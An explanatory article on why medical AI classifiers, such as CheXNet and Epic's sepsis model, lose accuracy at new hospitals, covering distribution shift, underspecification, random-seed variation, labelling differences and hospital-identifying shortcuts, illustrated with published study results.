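# Why medical AI models fail at new hospitals, and how stress tests reveal underspecification

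## How medical models are built and tested

Medical AI models are computer programs that use a patient's data to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a disease. Image classifiers are a common type in radiology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses from X-rays and other scans. They take in a scan and return a score between 0 and 1 for a finding such as pneumonia. Developers gather scans with known answers and run a training procedure that fits the model to them, rather than writing its rules by hand.

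A model built this way may be accurate at the hospitals that supplied its scans but less accurate at a new one. Some of the loss comes from distribution shift, which is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Some comes from models that rely on clues about which hospital a scan came from instead of signs of the disease. Another cause is underspecification, where one training procedure can produce many models that score about the same in development but behave differently elsewhere. Researchers look for these faults with stress tests, in which they select, regroup or alter the cases used to evaluate a model.

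### From labelled X-rays to a trained model

*CheXNet* (2017) described a classifier for chest X-rays that became a standard reference point. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues built it using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the model and tested it at other hospitals.

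Each X-ray needs a label, the answer that the model should give. There were too many images for people to reread, so the NIH labels came from software that searched the radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease. A "pneumonia" label therefore means that a report appeared to mention pneumonia. A doctor would also want matching symptoms before diagnosing it.

Zech and colleagues then randomly divided the patients into a training set (70%) for fitting the model, a tuning set (10%) for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and a test set (20%) for measuring the final model's performance. Many papers call the tuning set the "validation set", but medical statisticians use "validation" for almost any test of performance, which causes a lot of confusion.

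Developers have to split training and test images by patient, because two images of one person share anatomy and often the same lesion. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect of patient overlap on 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 recorded patients. When slices of one patient could fall on both sides of the split, balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across the three tumour types) was 0.03 to 0.05 higher than under a split by patient for all four models they trained. Part of that gap may reflect the different mix of slices in the two splits, but developers who split by image should expect their tests to overstate accuracy.

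The model itself is a neural network, in this case one with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, or weights. It starts with weights from earlier training on everyday photographs. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The network computes a probability for each finding on a small batch of X-rays, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. A loss function turns the errors into a number. The usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3.
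3. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch.

After each full pass through the training set, the program computes the loss on the tuning set. Zech and colleagues cut the size of the weight changes tenfold whenever a pass didn't improve this loss, and ended the training after three such passes. The data, the network design, these settings and the test for accepting the result together make up the pipeline.

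### Measuring accuracy

The trained model returns a score for each case, and somebody has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with pneumonia, and the threshold is 0.3. The counts below are invented.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
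| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, 90 of 270, or 33%. A lower threshold catches more disease but also produces more false alarms.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model flags 9 of those 10 along with 198 healthy people, and the positive predictive value drops to 4%.

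AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented test set contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 would mean the model gives the diseased case the higher score in 76,500 of them.

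AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. But halving the scores means fewer cases reach the operating threshold of 0.3, and it also disrupts calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk have the disease.

Ordinary design choices can have a similar effect. For the pneumonia-only version of CheXNet, Rajpurkar and colleagues weighted the loss so that the few positive images counted as much in total as the many negative ones. About 1.2% of the images were labelled with pneumonia. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would give a patient with a 1.2% risk a score of 0.5. Such a score is fine for ranking patients, but a doctor who read it as a 50% chance of pneumonia would greatly overestimate the risk.

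The model that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH data reached an AUC of 0.750 for pneumonia on the NIH test set. When they set the threshold to catch 95% of positive cases, as a screening programme might, the model also flagged about three in four of the images without pneumonia (a specificity of 24.7%). Of all the images it flagged, 1.5% were positive cases (the positive predictive value).

### Overfitting, and what an internal test can establish

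A network with almost seven million weights and far fewer training images can memorise accidents of the training data that do not recur in new cases, which is called overfitting. Smaller models also overfit. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fitted a simple statistical model to samples from a trial of injured patients, using four real predictors of death and ten columns of pure noise. The AUC with all 20,207 patients was 0.815. In small samples, when they scored the model on the same patients they had fitted it to, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

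Developers check for overfitting by scoring the model on cases kept out of training. If these cases come from the same hospitals as the training data, the check is called an internal test. Memorised details don't help with new cases, so an overfitted model does visibly worse on the test set than on the training set. A good internal result largely rules out overfitting, but only if no patient appears in both sets, the test set is large enough to give a precise figure, and the developers don't re-split the data until they get a result they like. Collins and colleagues generally disapprove of random splits because they waste data, but accept that a split may be unavoidable for deep networks, which take too long to train many times, as long as both parts are very large.

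The logic of the internal test also sets its limit. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write P for the distribution that produces the training cases, f for the trained model, and define the model's risk as

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with the image X and its label Y drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this average over all possible patients, but if the test cases are drawn at random from the same P, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of it, and the estimate becomes more precise as the test set grows. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a kind of contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. Another hospital has its own distribution, which the formula does not include, so even a test set of ten million NIH images would not extend the contract to that hospital. Even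 at the original hospital, the contract holds only while patients, equipment and practice stay the same.

An external test uses cases from hospitals that contributed nothing to training. Zech and colleagues tested the NIH model, with its weights unchanged, on 8,388 stored X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695. Overfitting in the usual sense does not explain the drop well, because the model had not seen the NIH test images either. At a third site, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care, the AUC was 0.725, but only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the result is about as consistent with a serious drop as with no drop.

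Positive predictive value at Mount Sinai was 40.1%, more than 25 times the NIH figure, even though the model ranked patients less well there and had slightly lower specificity. It was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 10.4, a sign that the predicted risks were much too close together.

Sensitivity held at 95% only because the researchers used the correct answers from each hospital to choose a new threshold there. A hospital that installs a model and keeps the developer's threshold may not get the same sensitivity, and it would need labelled cases of its own to measure it.

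### Random seeds

Two models with the same aggregate performance can give quite different results for individual patients, partly because training involves chance. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of image models, lists the split of the data, the starting weights and the randomness of the optimisation among the chance elements. Computers generate this randomness from a random seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence of "random" choices. The same seed should produce the same model again, but differences in hardware and software can prevent this, as Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*. Developers have no medical reason to prefer one seed to another.

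Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained CheXNet 50 times on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which in their set-up affected only the order of the training images. The AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.760, and all the values except the highest and lowest were within 0.023 of each other. Predictions for individual X-rays varied much more. The researchers ranked each image's score among all the scores for the same finding, and an image's highest and lowest ranks differed by 43 percentile points on average. One X-ray was at the 48th percentile for pneumonia in one run and at the 95th in another. The AUC can stay nearly constant despite these changes because it depends on how often images with pneumonia score higher than images without it. Over 22,433 test images, the pairs that change from the correct order to the wrong one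 are roughly offset by pairs that change the other way.

The 43 points somewhat exaggerate the practical problem, because they compare the two most extreme of 50 runs and because many shifts in rank don't move a case across the operating threshold. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, counted yes-or-no answers instead. They trained 50 models for each combination of dataset and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. On chest X-rays, two models picked at random gave the same answer about 96 to 97% of the time, so three or four answers in every hundred still depend on which of the two models the developer keeps.

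The AUC also varies more between training runs for some models than for others. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports repeating the final training stage of four chest X-ray models with three additional random seeds. The standard deviation of the AUC was at most 0.001 for two of the models but 0.014 for the most sensitive one, large enough to reverse a close comparison between models. A developer who trains a model only once cannot tell how sensitive its AUC is to the seed.

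### Works here, works elsewhere, improves care

When people say a medical model "works", they may mean that it is accurate on new patients at the hospital where it was developed, that it is accurate on patients elsewhere, or that patients do better when doctors use it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but published results often make it easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

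The title of the CheXNet paper claims "radiologist-level" pneumonia detection. The evidence was a comparison with four Stanford radiologists on 420 X-rays, all from the same NIH collection as the training images. The model scored higher than the radiologists' average on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The test was internal, and it was also artificial because the radiologists had neither the patient's history nor the side view that they would often consult in practice. The result supports the claim for new NIH patients, but the model's accuracy at Mount Sinai was unknown until somebody tested it there.

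An external test shows how a model performs in one place. Collins and colleagues object to the phrase "validated model" because performance varies between hospitals, countries and years, so no number of successful tests can prove a model valid everywhere. They acknowledge, however, that each good external result makes the next one more likely.

Even a model that performs well at every hospital may not improve care. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, and in the NIH data many X-rays that show a pneumothorax also show the tube. A classifier that had learned to detect tubes could score well wherever doctors use them but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who still need the diagnosis.

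*The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) treats benefit as part of external validation. Collins and colleagues leave clinical impact to later studies, such as a randomised trial. This separation seems safer, because a score computed on stored images cannot show what a doctor would have done with it. Pacholec and colleagues list the stages that follow testing on stored cases: a silent run on live patients whose results are not used in their care, a small-scale live evaluation, comparative trials, and monitoring for as long as the model is in use. Radiology research has mostly not reached these stages. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that most external AUCs were 0.90 or higher, but none of the studies it covered had deployed its model prospectively in live care.

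## What differs between hospitals and what each difference does

An internal test covers only the distribution P that produced the training cases, and every hospital has its own P. P is a joint distribution over images (X) and labels (Y), so it describes which images occur, how common the disease is, and which labels go with which images. Some differences in P make a model rank patients less accurately, while others affect only the predicted risks, which are much easier to correct.

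*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts these differences by the part of the joint distribution that changes. It adds a third, unobserved variable, Z, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. The last column of the table follows from the definitions and assumes that only one thing differs at a time.

| Type of shift | What differs | What changes | Effect on an unchanged model |
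|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Scanner, settings, image processing | P(X given Z) | AUC, calibration and the threshold can all suffer |
| Population | Age, sex, ethnicity, habits | P(Z) | AUC can rise or fall; calibration holds if the model learned the right risks for such patients |
| Prevalence | Share of cases with the disease | P(Y) | AUC stays the same; predicted risks and positive predictive value go wrong |
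| Manifestation | How the disease shows in the body | P(Z given Y) | AUC, calibration and the threshold can all suffer |
| Annotation | Labelling rules, skill of the labellers | P(Y given X) | All three can look worse against the new labels |

The types of shift that can occur depend on whether the disease produced the image or the image produced the label. To tell which, Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone digitally edits the image and asking whether the label would change. A laboratory result would stay the same, so the disease produced the image, and prevalence and manifestation shifts can occur. If the label is a tumour outline that a radiologist draws on the scan, it would change with the edit. The image therefore produced the label, and population and annotation shifts can occur. Labels taken from radiology reports, like those of the NIH collection, don't clearly fit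 either case, because a radiologist may consider blood tests as well as the image when writing the report.

### Scanners and image processing

An X-ray detector converts the dose it receives into pixel values along a curve called the response function, and the manufacturer's software then processes the image. The curve and the software can differ between machines, so two machines can produce different images of the same chest.

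Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to measure these effects separately. They trained a network to tell chests with COVID-19 from healthy ones on 300 X-rays from one Spanish hospital, all taken with the same model of Fujifilm machine. They then tested it on new images from that hospital and on three sets from a second one. Each set held 94 images, half of them from COVID-19 patients, and the same inclusion rules applied to all. The losses below are in hundredths of AUC.

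| Test images from the second hospital | Total loss | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Same Fujifilm machine | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Carestream machine: other image processing | 18.9 | 9.1 |
| General Electric machine: other processing and another type of response function | 33.5 | 14.6 |

On the General Electric images the network did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this mainly to the response function, which is plausible because rescaling pixel values to a common range cannot turn a linear curve into a logarithmic one. But the General Electric machine also processed its images differently, so the last step mixes two causes. Neither the machine model nor prevalence explains the first step. Differences between the patients may explain part of it, since their median age was 68 in the second hospital's Fujifilm test set and 61 in the first's. The estimates are also rough because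 there were so few images, and the 95% confidence interval for the first step runs from 4.5 to 15.4.

The study reports only AUC, which would stay the same if a new scanner raised every patient's score by 0.1. More patients would then cross an operating threshold of 0.3. If the hospital used the new scanner alongside an older one, the AUC would fall too, because some healthy patients scanned on the new one would score higher than diseased patients scanned on the old one.

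Developers usually try to correct for differences between hospitals by resampling images to a common resolution and standardising their brightness. But models sometimes fail because of other differences, which these steps don't address.

### Patient mix

In *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis* (2021), Krois, Garcia Cantu and colleagues trained networks to mark apical lesions (areas of disease around the tip of a tooth's root) using 500 dental X-rays from the Charité hospital in Berlin. They scored the marks pixel by pixel with F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. F1 was 54.1% on new Berlin images and 32.7% on images from a university hospital in Lucknow, India.

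The Lucknow images were brighter and had more contrast, so the team adjusted the Berlin training images to match and retrained the networks, but this did not help. The patients' earlier dental treatment did matter. Root-canal fillings appeared in 78% of the Berlin training images but only 28% of the Lucknow ones. The Berlin networks reached an F1 of 42.7% on Lucknow images with fillings and other repairs and 25.8% on images without them. Each group had only 30 images, but the difference is large and suggests that the networks relied on dental work as a clue to where the lesions were.

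Some of the gap between the cities probably arose because the Lucknow images were harder. When Krois and colleagues trained networks on Lucknow images alone, the networks scored 46.1% in Lucknow and 50.9% in Berlin. Anyone who subtracts an external score from an internal one counts this difference in difficulty as a failure of the model.

In theory, population shift is the mildest of the five. If only the patients differ, the right label for a given image is the same at both hospitals, so a model that has learned it stays right. Castro and colleagues guarantee this only if the training data include the kinds of patient found at the new hospital. Manifestation shift is worse because the disease itself looks different, as it might where patients arrive later and sicker. Nobody can correct for this without strong assumptions about how the appearance has changed.

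Researchers have studied differences in scanners and labels more than differences in patients. *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024) criticizes this imbalance in research on software that outlines abdominal organs.

### Disease prevalence

Prevalence is the one difference whose effect a hospital can work out on paper. Write p for the prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged patient has the disease is the probability of a flag given disease, times the prevalence, divided by the overall probability of a flag. Flags come from diseased patients (Se × p) and from healthy ones ((1 − Sp) × (1 − p)), so

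PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

The positive predictive value of a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 34%, close to the pneumonia rate in the Mount Sinai images, it is 0.306 / (0.306 + 0.066), or 82%. At 1%, close to the NIH rate, it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8%, so eleven of every twelve alarms are false.

The predicted risks go wrong too, and Bayes' rule also supplies the correction. It is simplest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. For a patient with image x,

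odds of disease = [P(x given disease) / P(x given no disease)] × [p / (1 − p)].

The first bracket expresses how much more often such an image occurs among the sick than among the healthy. If that is the same at both hospitals, only the second bracket changes, and

new odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)].

A predicted risk of 50% means odds of 1. If the prevalence falls from 34% to 1%, the formula multiplies those odds by 0.0101 / 0.515, or about 0.02, so the corrected risk is about 2%. The same formula undoes the weighting in the pneumonia-only version of CheXNet, because that weighting in effect trained the model at a prevalence of 50%.

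The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking or the AUC. A hospital that keeps the old scores and the old threshold also keeps the old sensitivity and specificity. But in the example above, a hospital that corrects the scores and leaves the threshold at 0.3 flags only patients whose old score exceeded about 0.96, so it will miss many of the sick.

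All this assumes that diseased cases look the same at both hospitals, and that healthy cases do too. Castro and colleagues give an example of how easily this assumption fails. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so the benign lesions in a dataset with biopsy results look unusually like cancer. A clinic that photographs every mole has a lower prevalence of cancer, and its benign cases also look less like cancer. The formula corrects only for the difference in prevalence.

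The calibration slope can partly check whether a difference in prevalence alone explains a model's errors at a new hospital. Correcting for prevalence adds the same amount to every prediction on the logarithmic scale, so a difference in prevalence alone leaves the slope of a well-calibrated model at 1. The slope of 10.4 that Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai therefore suggests another problem, either some other difference between the hospitals or poor calibration at the original hospital.

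### Labelling rules

Two hospitals may also give different labels to the same patient. Castro and colleagues mention that grading scales can differ slightly between centres, and that trainees may do the labelling at one centre and senior radiologists at another. A model's measured accuracy can then fall even if its predictions stay the same. Castro and colleagues see no clear general solution other than aligning the labels or relabelling some cases.

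The best-known dispute of this kind is over a model that Epic Systems sells to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record software. Epic developed the first version of the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health organisations. That version is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of entries in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100.

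*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on stored data from the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had not contributed to its development. The data covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

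Epic called the set-up hypothetical. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes the company's statement that the threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff, that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The last point is fair, but the threshold is a weaker defence. AUC does not depend on the threshold, a higher one would have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases, and the threshold used, 6, was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Wong and colleagues did not test the effect of local tuning.

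A better explanation is that the two sides labeled sepsis differently. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports comments from the study's senior researcher, Karandeep Singh. He points out that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh adds that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, since the two sides were measuring different things. The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a new definition of sepsis, so it can't be attributed to the move alone.

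Epic adopted the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, for the second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. That makes results easier to compare, but the definition may place the onset of sepsis too late to be useful. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time.

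### Clinical workflow

Patient records describe what staff did as well as the patient's condition. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order enters the record before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. The same patient can therefore produce different records at hospitals with different workflows, just as different scanners can produce different images of the same patient.

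In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the first Epic model depended on such traces. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and changed only when they stopped counting predictions.

- With all scores up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87.
- With scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62.
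- With scores from before the first sign that staff were treating or testing for sepsis, it was 0.47, no better than chance.

In 85% of the sepsis cases, signs that staff suspected sepsis appeared before the patient met the criteria, so much of the model's apparent skill came from periods when staff already suspected it. Part of the decline in performance may have another cause, because the record contains fewer measurements early in a stay. Still, a model that relies on doctors' orders will behave differently at hospitals where doctors order tests earlier, later or routinely.

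Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model under different workflows and found that it benefited patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a supporting study from MetroHealth in Cleveland, where patients received antibiotics faster and had better outcomes. The two findings are compatible, because an alert can speed up treatment that a doctor was already considering.

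### The second Epic model at four health systems

The largest recent test is Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Scores were recorded live after each system switched to the model's second version. The researchers then found the cutoff score that gave 60% sensitivity at each system.

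| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among tested encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

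The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the second did better at every one. But Epic had changed the type of model, addressed earlier criticisms of its method and added local tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped. Alerts may also have inflated the result, because they can prompt staff to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

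Even after tuning, hospitals needed different thresholds to reach the same sensitivity. A threshold of 37 gave 60% sensitivity at Emory, but it would have caught a smaller share of cases at Michigan, where 60% sensitivity required a threshold of 14. Specificity, rather than prevalence, explains why a flag was less likely to be right at Michigan than at MetroHealth. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, but 17% of patients without sepsis triggered a flag there, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. By Bayes' rule, if Michigan had had MetroHealth's specificity, its positive predictive value would have been about 39% instead of 13%.

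Wong and colleagues suggest that patient mix explains this. The model did worse at the two systems that contributed only large referral hospitals, where patients stay longer and more of them develop sepsis after admission. The researchers did not test this explanation, but an earlier study of the model's first version is consistent with it. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes that study, which compared nine hospitals with over 800,000 encounters and found that the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Higher prevalence cannot by itself lower an AUC, so the more likely cause is that very sick patients without sepsis look much like patients with it. Patient mix can also change over time within one hospital. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals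 shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021) reports that Epic's sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients.

The last row of the table shows a workflow effect. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all sepsis there rather than 60%. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, and a slow laboratory leaves more patients without a usable score.

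### Contextual errors

A missing blood count may mean that the laboratory is slow at one hospital and that the doctor saw no cause for concern at another. A model that receives only the record cannot tell which. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting mistakes contextual errors, which are outputs that look right given the medical record but are wrong because context is missing or misunderstood. The paper is mainly about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many medical tasks. It names two common causes of these errors: distribution shift between the training setting and the place of use, and training on general medical literature, exam-style questions or narrow tasks, which leave out much of the complexity of real care.

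The second cause would remain even if two hospitals had identical patients and equipment, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Li and colleagues doubt that developers can keep up by retraining or carefully instructing a model for every setting. They propose "context-switching" models that adjust to the specialty, the population and the available data while in use. Their opinion article, published as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, contains no experiment that measures how common contextual errors are or how many such a model would avoid.

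## Models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease

A chest X-ray contains clues to which hospital it came from, such as the style of the left/right marker, the brightness of the borders and the patient's position in the frame. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, these clues help to predict the label, and a model trained only to lower the loss will use them. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

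The founding experiment in radiology is the study by Zech and colleagues, which included more than the external tests of their NIH model described earlier.

### Pooling hospitals with unequal pneumonia rates

The study covered 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Indiana and Mount Sinai, with 42,396 coming from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each model's AUC for pneumonia on images not used in its training.

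| Trained on | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | Both test sets mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model's large improvement, to an internal score of 0.931, appears only when the test set mixes images from the two hospitals. On images from one hospital at a time, it did about as well as the model trained only at that hospital.

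This follows from the definition of AUC, which is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one other image, in which the pneumonia image scores higher, with ties counting half. In the mixed test set, about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image 1 and every NIH image 0 therefore orders 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%, of the pairs correctly without using anything in the lungs. Another 25% of pairs tie because both images come from the same hospital. The total is 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. The pooled model's scores imply that it correctly ordered about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals, but only about 79% of the pairs from the same hospital.

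If two X-rays, one from each hospital, show equally suspicious shadows, the Mount Sinai patient's odds of having a pneumonia label are about 43 times higher because of the difference in prevalence. A model that adjusts for the hospital predicts the pooled labels better than one that uses only the lungs, so using this shortcut is correct for the task the developers set. The shortcut is therefore a structural failure, meaning that every well-trained model from the pipeline shares it and retraining with another random seed would not remove it.

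In Indiana the pooled model's AUC was 0.815, significantly below 0.931. That was still the highest AUC of the three models there, so pooling may have helped a little, perhaps by supplying more training images. With only 39 pneumonia cases in the Indiana data, the confidence intervals overlap too much to tell whether it did.

### Recognising the hospital and the department

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. The network was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%).

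The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue to the hospital, but the network could identify it without them. The researchers divided each image into 49 squares and had the network predict the hospital separately from each one. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. This somewhat overstates how widely the clues are spread, because the network's last layer combines information from well beyond each square. Still, clues outside the markers are to be expected, because image processing and file compression affect the whole image.

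Clues of this kind also exist within a single hospital. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive held the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images. A model trained and tested at one hospital can therefore learn a shortcut that raises its internal test score.

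Researchers trained these networks solely to find such clues, so the networks' success proves that the clues exist but not that a pneumonia model uses them.

### Artificial pneumonia rates

To find out whether pneumonia models use the hospital to make predictions, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital was associated with the disease. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women, but the researchers divided the cases between the hospitals differently each time. They trained a model on each set and tested it on held-out patients from the same mixture and on the Indiana images.

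| NIH rate | Mount Sinai rate | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The middle column follows from the rates by the same arithmetic as before. The internal AUC rose as the hospital became more informative about the disease, whichever hospital had the higher rate, but the Indiana AUC did not. Indiana patients come from neither the NIH nor Mount Sinai, so the ability to tell those two apart doesn't help there. It may make predictions worse if some Indiana images look more like Mount Sinai's and get higher scores for that reason.

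The apparent steady fall in the Indiana column is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819) and the last row (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The evidence is much stronger for the gap between internal and external AUC, which was significant for all four unbalanced sets.

The main comparisons have more serious limits. The loss at a new hospital was significant in three of the five comparisons, and the other two used the small Indiana set. Labelling rules also differed. The Mount Sinai software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the NIH software was stricter and people labelled the Indiana images by hand. Most Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The drops in AUC between hospitals therefore have several causes. The tests with artificial rates avoid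 much of this problem because the hospitals and labelling rules stayed the same from row to row.

### COVID-19 detectors

When COVID-19 appeared, many research teams built detectors for chest X-rays by taking the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. A model trained on such data can reach an AUC of 1 in an internal test just by recognising which collection an image came from. Some teams used X-rays of children aged one to five as the negatives, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, so a model could separate the two groups by lung size.

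DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this type. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from journal articles and websites with negatives from the NIH collection. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, but its positives came from several hospitals and its negatives from one. Models trained on the first dataset lost half their performance on the second, and those trained on the second also did badly on the first.

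The team checked some possible innocent explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might be less prone to pick up incidental detail, did no better on outside data. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so positive patients whose lungs looked normal cannot fully explain the gap.

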